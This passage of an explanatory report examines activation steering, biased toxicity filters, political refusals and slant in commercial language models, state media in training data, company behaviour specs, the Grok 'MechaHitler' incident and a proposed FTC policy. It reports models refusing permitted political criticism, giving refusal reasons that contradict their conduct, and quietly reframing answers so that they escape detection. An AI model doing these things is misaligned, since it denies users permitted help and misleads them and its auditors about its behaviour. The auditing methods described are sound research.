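That experiment used steering to restore a dialect, but the researchers warn that reversing the direction could suppress it. A toxicity direction that overlapped with a dialect direction could have a similar effect. Toxicity may also overlap with identity. In three models, *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that neurons associated with Black identity also promoted offensive racial terms. Suppressing those neurons to remove the slurs might also remove ordinary mentions of Black people. More generally, side effects of steering are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found them throughout a set of 67 behaviours in three open models.

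Nobody appears to have published a test that steers a recent model away from toxicity and then compares the effects across dialects or identity groups, as Xu and colleagues did for GPT-2. There is strong evidence that current classifiers flag harmless text as toxic, but the evidence that activation steering makes models stop producing such text is still indirect. The experiment would take little new work because the tweets and the steering methods already exist.

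### Why most flagged text can be harmless

When toxicity is rare, even a fairly accurate filter flags more legitimate text than toxic text. In an invented example, 2 percent of a model's outputs are toxic, and a filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. For outputs in one dialect, it wrongly flags 10 percent.

| | Most outputs | Outputs in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
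| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Toxic | 200 | 200 |
| Toxic and flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Legitimate but flagged | 490 | 980 |
| All flagged | 670 | 1,160 |
| Legitimate share of flagged outputs | 73% | 84% |

The filter correctly passes 95 percent of legitimate outputs, but there are 49 times as many of them as toxic ones, so most of the outputs it flags are legitimate. For half of the flagged outputs to be toxic, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 1.8 percent.

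The filter can be worth using despite its high share of false alarms. It blocks 490 legitimate outputs to stop 180 toxic ones, or about 2.7 legitimate outputs for each toxic one. If a toxic output does more than 2.7 times as much harm as the loss of a legitimate one, the filter does more good than harm. In the dialect, the ratio is 5.4 to one. A developer who looked only at the total might judge the filter worthwhile without noticing that speakers of the dialect lose twice as many legitimate outputs for each toxic one stopped.

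The same numbers apply to steering if a classifier of this kind decides which outputs to steer. Steering would then push 490 legitimate outputs away from toxicity, perhaps changing a few words rather than losing the whole text. Without the classifier, it would push all 9,800.

### Speech that resembles toxicity

Some false alarms come from dialect or a single word. Others come from text that contains abusive language but uses it for a purpose other than abuse. These examples are invented.

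| Content | Example | What a model would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | A gay man invites "all my favourite queers" to a birthday party | Who is speaking, to whom, and how they use the word |
| Testimony | "He called me a worthless cow and said he'd drown the dog." | That the writer is reporting abuse, and who will read the report |
| Counterspeech | "You called us vermin. We're your neighbours." | The message it answers |
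| History | A lesson that quotes a 1930s poster calling Jews parasites | The date, the source and the purpose of the quotation |
| Fiction | A bully's lines in a novel about a school | Which character is speaking, and what the scene is for |
| Translation | A witness's account of a threat, translated for a court | The original words, and how strong they sound to native speakers |

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, because even knowing the speaker's identity doesn't settle whether a post is hateful. Chance and colleagues told their 21 raters to assume that a post's author belonged to the community the slur targets. The raters still agreed only slightly more often than they would have at random about whether to report the post as hate speech (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When they assumed the author was an outsider, agreement was 0.15. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's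 scores matched the raters' answers about outsiders better than their answers about community members, so it was in effect scoring most posts as if outsiders had written them. The raters came from networks of AI researchers, and other raters might agree more or less.

Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs, because it belongs to no community that could have reclaimed them. This is persuasive when a chatbot writes in its own voice, but less so when a user asks for help editing a party invitation that uses them, because the words are then the user's own. Welbl and colleagues accept that their approach would be wrong for some applications.

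For testimony, the exact words can matter more than the general meaning. A model steered away from toxicity might turn the example into "He was often unkind and made threats about a pet", which would be less useful to a judge deciding whether to grant a protection order. The evidence on whether safety systems obstruct such accounts is mixed. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 counselling transcripts through three moderation systems. OpenAI's service flagged 2 percent and Google's ShieldGemma 1 percent. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 28 percent, but about nine in ten of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers much of what a counsellor does. Most of the conversations passed, and the systems erred mainly by missing harm. The best of them caught only 34 percent of the harm that human readers had identified. The study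 tested only flagging, and a steered model could still soften an account that no filter would block.

For counterspeech, history, fiction and translation, the conversation often already contains much of the necessary context. A user who asks for a bully's dialogue usually says that it is for a novel, and a translator's source text is in the prompt. But adding a fixed vector changes the model's activations by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A milder bully may only weaken a scene, but softening a threat in a court translation misstates the evidence. Users can also give false context, such as by asking for a scene in a story when they want an insulting message to send to a former partner, so a model that accepts every stated purpose offers little protection.

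### What detoxification protects

Abuse also silences people. Someone who leaves a discussion after weeks of threats loses more speech than someone whose joke a filter removed. Hartmann and colleagues point to research that links online abuse to the suppression of marginalised people's voices, worse mental health and violence. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook that concluded the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

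Language models can add to this abuse even when nobody asks for it. Welbl and colleagues gave their unfiltered model harmless openings and generated 25 continuations of each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 44 percent of the openings, and the strictest data filter reduced this to 17 percent. Human raters also perceived less toxicity after detoxification, including in continuations of tweets in African American English, the dialect that detoxification is said to harm. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for that dialect and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. Each figure rests on only 100 samples, so the difference between the dialects means little, but perceived toxicity fell for both.

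Many people would rather not see abuse in a chatbot's replies, and a school or a helpline has good reason to prevent it. People did spend less time on social media in the experiment that hid toxic posts, but spending time on something doesn't mean approving of it. Detoxifying a chatbot is also a milder restriction than deleting someone's post, because users can still write whatever they like. This defence is weaker when the model summarises, translates or edits another person's words, especially if the reader never sees the original.

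False alarms often silence the same people whom abuse targets, so it is a mistake to treat false alarms and missed abuse as a conflict between free speech and safety. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. In their example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old and harmless when an older sibling is planning a surprise present. If a developer makes a vocabulary-based system less sensitive to spare a dialect, the dialect's speakers also lose protection from real abuse.

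### Which remedies help

Better examples are the most direct remedy for a faulty direction. In the invented model at the start of this section, all the neutral texts were in standard English. If 20 of the 100 are instead friendly texts in African American English, the neutral average becomes (0, 1), and the direction becomes

(0, 1) − (4, 1) = (−4, 0)

The push no longer affects the dialect, even though the 20 mislabelled texts are still among the toxic examples. Correcting those labels would help too, and Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling raters about dialect is an easy first step. Balancing works only for the groups and subjects a developer thinks to include. For subjects other than dialect, a developer could borrow a method from *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases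 and had GPT-4o write sentences that used them to encourage or teach.

Gates limit the damage to ordinary text, but they still turn steering on when whatever controls them mistakes harmless text for toxic text. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) tested gated steering on a small Gemma model by asking it about toxic concepts. With a gate that checked each token, the model still answered coherently, but steering altered some of the toxic words. A student could therefore get a sound explanation of a slur's history without being able to tell which slur it was about. This gate also reduced toxicity less than constant steering did. A gate that checked the whole input reduced toxicity about as much as constant steering, but once it opened, steering would affect the harmless parts of a reply too.

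Exceptions are easy to add when a classifier follows a written policy. Chance and Chang added an exception for reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the exception also made real abuse more likely to pass.

Another approach is to erase information about dialect or race from the activations, so that a classifier can't use it. Simai and colleagues tested erasure on tweets labelled by dialect, but they caution that it doesn't guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give false reassurance. Erasure also suits a classifier better than a model that writes, because a model without information about a user's dialect would be less able to reply in it.

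We can trust these remedies only if we see separate results for each group. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Developers need to report missed abuse alongside false alarms, because a system that flags almost nothing in a language will have a very low false-alarm rate there. They also need large enough samples, because the best and worst results among eleven groups will differ somewhat by chance even if the system serves them all equally.

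Balancing the examples and reporting results by group are the best places to start, because balancing addresses a cause of the problem and the group results show whether it worked. Ong and colleagues found that developers can predict many side effects of steering from the unsteered model, which could help them choose which groups and subjects to test first. Fixing the remaining errors mostly requires context, some of it sensitive. Hartmann and colleagues want future toxicity measures to take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, but they acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about the people a leak could hurt most. For example, a system that required users to say whether the party host was gay before it helped with the invitation would make fewer mistakes about slurs, but some users would be safer not telling it.

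## How political speech can be suppressed

A model can also refuse to write political criticism that contains no slurs, threats or insults. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that punish their critics. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the research.

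The Board studied refusals in deployed models, not activation steering. Its results are relevant to steering because a developer could produce the same pattern with a direction, and users would be even less likely to notice.

### Whom the models would criticise

In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent seven kinds of request to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for text that justified violence or joked about it. In each of ten places, the targets were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. With five repetitions, there were 14,000 requests, and 13,524 got a response.

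Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have and enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal.

On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the permissive places and 34 percent of those criticizing the restrictive ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as these eight show.

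| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a single company-wide rule is unlikely to explain the results. Most models refused to write flyers more often than poems, perhaps because a flyer can bring people to a protest.

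Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan and 47.5 percent of those about the other permissive places. Models may be responding to how sensitive a subject is, and not only to local law. The Board also chose the ten places by hand. Protesting is more dangerous in the restrictive places, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the danger. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

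The reasons models gave for refusing often contradicted their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, in one case on the grounds that it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king to a user in Australia. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable accounts of why a model refused, so a model may cite a policy it does not have.

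Requests for opinions produced a different pattern, with models refusing 41 percent of them for both groups of places. When they answered, models were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The second result mostly reflects caution. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the 145 such answers about permissive places. Risk is the wrong basis for judging whether there are good reasons to protest, because the danger of arrest is a reason to stay at home but doesn't weaken the grievance.

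Most of these differences come from a few models that rarely refused. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable opinion of China's authorities in all 60 of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its answers about China and 2 percent of those about Turkey. Models refused 94 percent of requests involving violence for permissive places and 92 percent for restrictive ones, which is not a significant difference. So most models can apply a restriction fairly evenly across countries.

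### What could cause the refusals

The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause from outputs alone. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, suggests that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. At least four causes are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
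|---|---|
| Training data | The pattern exists before safety training, and changes when researchers change the training text |
| Safety training that treats criticism as inflammatory | The pattern appears only after safety training, and refusals rise with the heat of the request |
| An explicit rule | Company documents or government orders contain it, or refusals follow a list of topics however mild the question |
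| A filter outside the model | The same parameters answer freely when someone runs them without the filter |

A filter is the least likely explanation for the Board's results. The Board switched off the optional filters of the cloud services it used. It also ran the Llama and DeepSeek models on Google's cloud, so filters on Meta's or DeepSeek's own servers can't account for their refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1's restrictions carry over to models trained on its output, which also suggests that training is the cause.

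Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must also pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, while the other five refused less than 3 percent. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so general differences in data or ability can't fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was a version released before the rules took effect, but it also came out of academic research. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

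Varying how heated a question's wording is can help distinguish a rule about a topic from general caution. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that Chinese models refused even the plain question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more as the wording became more intense. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) similarly removes the political framing from a prompt and tests only whether the model can answer questions about the topic. A model that still refuses is avoiding the topic rather than a harmful request.

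In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided the Board's problem of comparing places that differ in many ways. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that each request was about China, a democracy or an invented place. Models developed in China refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about the democracy and 29 percent of those about invented places. Models developed in the United States refused 23 percent, zero and 0.3 percent, respectively. Three of the four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were newer than the same companies' models in the Board's study. The fourth, GPT-4o, was older.

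The requests also varied in whether they would help people organise. American models refused 15 percent of requests to help with organising and only 0.5 percent of requests to express an opinion. Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests to express support for it. This resembles earlier research findings that Chinese censors of social media suppress collective action more than criticism. The resemblance doesn't explain how the pattern got into the models, and Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't tell whether the cause is over-cautious compliance, safety training or training data.

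### State media in the training data

Governments can influence a model without contacting its developer by publishing large amounts of their own text online. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 percent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a report for *Fortune*, sets this research beside the Board's results.

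To test whether such text changes a model, they further trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little or no Chinese state media, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80 percent of the time. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), state-scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, so the language alone doesn't explain the change. Osmonbekov reports that after 64,000 articles, the model stopped calling China an autocracy and described it as democratic.

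The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters who didn't know which language an answer came from found the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language if its press was less free. When the team repeated the original tests on newer models, every model was still more favourable to China in Chinese.

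This is strong evidence that state media can slant a model, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the training text. The evidence that it did slant commercial models is weaker, because Chinese and English text differ in many other ways. The findings also don't explain very well why models refused the Board's requests, because Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were, not whether models answered, and the requests were all in English.

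Such a slant can also come from sources other than states. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia generated by xAI's model. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to right-wing users. Whoever chooses the training text also chooses the model's initial political leaning, even if unintentionally.

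### Political directions inside a model

A developer who wanted to change a model's politics directly would need a direction for them. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found one for the American divide between liberals and conservatives. They prompted three open chat models to write the beginnings of statements by each of 552 American politicians, and recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they then trained a linear formula to predict a politician's position, as measured by votes in Congress, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

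A linear formula trained on the best attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat ranked politicians left out of the training much as their votes did (a correlation of 0.85). More flexible, nonlinear formulas did no better overall. The linear formulas also predicted the slant of news outlets when the model imitated those outlets (a correlation of 0.80 for the 32 best heads together), so they captured more than a list of politicians.

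A direction like this can be used both to measure slant and to change it. In an invented case with two entries, suppose the formula multiplies the first entry by 0.2 and the second by −0.1. An activation of (1, 3) then has a score of

0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1

which is slightly liberal. Adding four times the direction (0.2, −0.1) gives (1.8, 2.6), with a score of

0.2 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.1

which is slightly conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein showed that changing activations in this way could make a model's essays more liberal or more conservative. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, shifted models' political answers in several languages with a similarly simple method.

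The method may not work on every model. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), steering along political directions made a base model's text partisan, but the version with alignment training kept producing balanced text. A single axis also describes politics crudely. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that it can mix up separate concepts, and it would give little information about whether Reed took a developer's money.

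In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) located the suppression of sensitive topics in the activations of open models. Steering could therefore plausibly serve political ends, although none of this work shows that a company or government has used it that way in a public service.

### Why a slanted answer is harder to notice

Suppose Hale asks for a flyer accusing Reed of corruption. If the model refuses, Hale knows it and can write the flyer without the model or try another one. If the model writes that "some residents have questions about the library decision", Hale can still see that the accusation is missing. But if a newcomer to the town asks what the quarrel is about and gets a similarly softened answer, it will look complete, because the newcomer has nothing to compare it with.

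Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found that models that can read images had shifted from refusing to answer to giving slanted answers. They showed nine models politically sensitive pictures, or named the subjects, and checked whether the answers advanced the Chinese government's account. One answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of slanted answers rose from 5 to 33 percent, while refusals fell from 9 to 5 percent. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals but less than 5 percent of the slanted answers.

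The percentages are estimates because language models did most of the judging and human experts agreed with one another much less about slant than about refusals. The automatic judges missed more than half of the answers that most experts called slanted, so the true rates of slant may be higher. The newer Qwen models also differ in size and design, so political training may not be the only reason for the trend.

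Even text-only models can hide a restriction in this way. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the political requests, for example by pointing users to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

### How an auditor could find it

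Matched prompts can reveal a slant that no single answer would show. The auditor writes two requests that differ in one respect, such as the country, and compares the answers. Real governments behave differently, so a milder answer about one of them may simply be accurate. To rule this out, the auditor can supply the facts:

"The government of [country] closed twelve newspapers without a court order. Write a short news item."

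The auditor runs this test many times with each country's name, because a model's answers vary, and includes an invented country as a check. Raters who can't see the country names then record whether each item includes how many newspapers were closed, that there was no court order, and that the government was responsible. "Twelve newspapers have ceased publication" would leave out the last two.

Suppose 90 of 100 items about Chile mention the missing court order, but only 60 of 100 about Thailand do. The difference is 30 percentage points, and its standard error is

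√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 points. A gap five times that size is very unlikely to be chance. The same test works for two languages or two political parties.

A model that softens every accusation equally will still pass this test. In the Board's study, GPT-5.2 showed almost no gap between the two groups of places, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests for criticism of each. So an auditor also needs a standard that doesn't come from the model. Yang and colleagues listed in advance the facts that a faithful description of each image should contain. For the invented news item, the facts in the prompt can serve as the standard.

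An auditor also can't tell from matched prompts whether a slant comes from steering, training or a hidden instruction. An auditor with access to the system could rerun the prompts with α set to zero, and if the gap disappears, steering caused it. An auditor with access to activations could also look for topics that the model handles unusually. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 and found that politically sensitive topics about China stood out more than any other group, though it draws no conclusion about anyone's intent.

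### When a restriction is justified

Some restrictions on political speech are legitimate. To judge them, the Oversight Board relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the right to seek, receive and share information. It allows a state to restrict expression only through a clear and public law (legality) and for one of a few accepted purposes, such as protecting other people's rights or public order (legitimate aim). The restriction must be needed for that purpose (necessity) and go no further than the purpose requires (proportionality).

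The treaty binds only states, but under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect the same rights, so the test can guide them too. The table shows how the test applies to three invented cases.

| | State order | Company rule | Accidental bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | A government secretly orders a company to block all criticism of its king, worldwide | A company publishes a rule against protest flyers about any national leader, to keep users safe | A model has learned to refuse flyers about some kings, and nobody intended it |
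| Legality | Fails: users can't know the order exists | Passes, if the model follows the rule as written | Fails: there is no rule |
| Legitimate aim | Fails: sparing a ruler from criticism isn't an accepted purpose | Passes: protecting people from harm is one | Fails: nobody chose an aim |
| Necessity | Fails: there is no valid aim to serve | Doubtful: a warning might protect users as well | Fails, for the same reason as the order |
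| Proportionality | Fails: it reaches users in other countries | Doubtful: it also blocks flyers that put nobody in danger | Fails: users lose speech and nobody gains |

Publishing the order as a law would fix only the first failure. Even a published law is incompatible with the treaty if it penalises criticism of the authorities, according to the UN committee that interprets the treaty. A company may still have to obey such a law where it applies, but it can limit the damage, as social media companies sometimes do by blocking a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A restriction trained into a model's parameters, however, applies wherever that model is used.

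The company rule is the easiest to defend. A user in Riyadh who prints a flyer against the crown prince could go to prison, and a model usually can't tell where its user is. But refusing takes the decision away from the person who bears the risk, and it doesn't help a user in Brisbane, who doesn't face that risk. A model could instead write the flyer and add a warning about the law. The rule also can't be defended if the model applies it to Xi Jinping but not to Donald Trump, because the model is then following a different rule from the published one.

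Accidental bias fails every part of the test, but the test was designed for deliberate restrictions, so it is a poor guide to blame for accidental ones. A company has a duty to its users to look for such biases and correct them. If it knows about a bias and leaves it in place, the bias is harder to call accidental. The Board wants companies to test for these effects throughout development, publish how they respond to government demands, and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

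### Whether a private model's silence is censorship

Critics of this approach can object that only governments censor. A newspaper that rejects a letter hasn't censored the writer, and a company that doesn't want its product to write protest flyers is using a similar freedom. Users can write their own flyers or use Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer the Board requested. Forcing a company to produce political material would itself interfere with free expression.

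Some researchers who study censorship support the objection. Pan and Xu use "censorship" only for restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. By that definition, a Chinese company that follows the 2023 rules is censoring, but an American model that refuses to criticise the Thai king probably isn't, since no government is known to have demanded it. The Board's term "censorship-by-proxy" is broader and covers restrictions that nobody may have intended. Cyberey and Evans use "censorship" more broadly still, and point out that whether people call a restriction safety or censorship depends on their values.

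The objection is right about the word, and it is a good reason not to force companies to write flyers, but it is a weaker defence of hiding the restriction. Someone whose letter is rejected knows that the newspaper rejected it, and readers usually know the paper's politics. Someone who uses a translation service or a news app may not know which company's model it uses, and so can't switch to another. Thousands of products can also use the same model, so restrictions on it affect more people than any editor's decisions.

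A government can also suppress political speech by privately asking a company to soften its model's answers about the country's leader. Users would see the same bland text if the company had made the choice itself, so they can't tell which happened unless the company discloses such requests.

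## How companies and governments set the target

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, including limits on what the models write, and train the models to follow it. Both documents focus on the behaviour the company wants rather than the method for producing it, so the same rule could guide preference training, a system prompt or a steering direction.

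The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change most of the other defaults. Users can change "user" rules by asking explicitly, unless the business has ruled that out. Context alone can override a "guideline" rule, so someone who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two updates since that version, the second in August 2026, and mention no change to the rules on hateful content, abuse or political balance.

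Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build biological weapons, and none of them concerns offensive speech.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt for protected groups | Root rule against it, with an exception for critical or educational discussion | The model weighs the harm against the value of the content |
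| Insults to an individual | None by default, but a user can ask for them | The model uses its judgement; users can ask for harsh feedback |
| Tone | Warm and frank by default; context can change it | Businesses and users can adjust it, and users can ask for crude language |
| Contested political questions | Balanced by default; businesses and users can change this | Balanced by default, in neutral terms; businesses can change this |
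| What users may not see | Some internal policies, and instructions from OpenAI or a business | Some detailed guidelines, and instructions from a business |

OpenAI's strictest rule on offensive speech depends on who counts as a protected group. In OpenAI's examples, a model helps write a flatmate advertisement that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people. It refuses to help a child taunt a schoolmate for being gay, but it mocks a short, balding professor who asks for a roast. Under these rules, a model could probably write Hale a rude limerick about Reed, because being a councillor isn't a protected characteristic.

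The rules also protect Hale's accusation better than a toxicity score would. OpenAI tells its models to translate, paraphrase or summarise text that a user supplies, even if they would refuse to write it from scratch, because the user already has it. A summary that kept "corrupt coward" would therefore follow the rules, and a steering direction that removed the phrase would push the model away from OpenAI's published target.

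OpenAI wants its models to set out the main views on contested political questions without taking a side, though they should state plainly that slavery is wrong. They should also argue for positions across the spectrum on request, and never avoid a subject only because it is controversial. OpenAI says that refusing to discuss such a subject "is itself a form of agenda". The Oversight Board's tests showed that actual behaviour can fall well short of these aims.

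A business can override the model's default balance without telling its users. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for the model's view gets a one-sided reply with no explanation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Read literally, that promise wouldn't cover changes to the model's activations.

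If a business tells a model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say it can't answer in miles. But if the business marks an instruction as confidential, the model may follow it without telling the user. OpenAI also acknowledges that its public Model Spec omits some internal policy distinctions. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

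### What a change of tone did to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised a few days later. xAI said that an update to the surrounding software had added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for about 16 hours, and that the language model itself had not changed.

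xAI ran tests to find which lines were responsible and blamed three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to echo hate speech already in the thread.

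The instruction to match a post's tone has no political content, but in a thread of antisemitic posts it helped to produce more antisemitism. A developer who tested it only on ordinary posts would have seen a harmless change of style, such as chatty replies about gardening. A steering vector for casual or provocative writing could fail in the same way, although this case involved a prompt. xAI had an interest in blaming a brief technical fault, and it gave no figures from its tests. The evidence that a few added sentences were enough is therefore stronger than the evidence about which one mattered most.

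### The theory that hidden steering deceives consumers

Grok's posts alarmed people who want companies to restrain their models more. The US government has focused on the opposite worry, that companies change a model's answers to serve ideological aims. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which concerns state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how federal law on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to such changes, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

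On July 1, 2026, after a 2-to-0 vote, the FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 and was open for comment until July 31. The agency does not appear to have made it final. Even a final statement would have limited force, because policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency gives, according to a briefing by the law firm BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

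Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the argument that consumers expect AI products to give the best answer they can within technical and financial limits, because AI companies have spent years marketing them that way. On this argument, a company may have deceived consumers if it steers its model away from a correct answer without telling them. The FTC uses "steer" broadly, for training as well as for changes made while a model writes.

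To win a case, the agency would have to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning important to their decisions. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, points out in its comments that the agency wouldn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

The FTC applies this theory to Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says "appears to coerce companies" into changing outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. As first passed in 2024, the law mainly required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but the state has since revised it. According to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering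 a model to comply with such a law may still deceive consumers. The FTC adds that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

The Colorado example assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center disputes this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Toxicity classifiers are a good counterexample, since correcting one that mistakes African American English for abuse would make it both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy can conflict in other cases, such as when a law requires equal outcomes for groups that differ in a relevant way. A regulator would have to show that a particular law forces this trade-off.

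### Objections, and the agency's best reply

In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), advocacy groups with a long record of opposing government control of speech, argue that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which answers are accurate enough. They compare it to a newspaper policy that few people would call consumer protection: an agency announces that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer.

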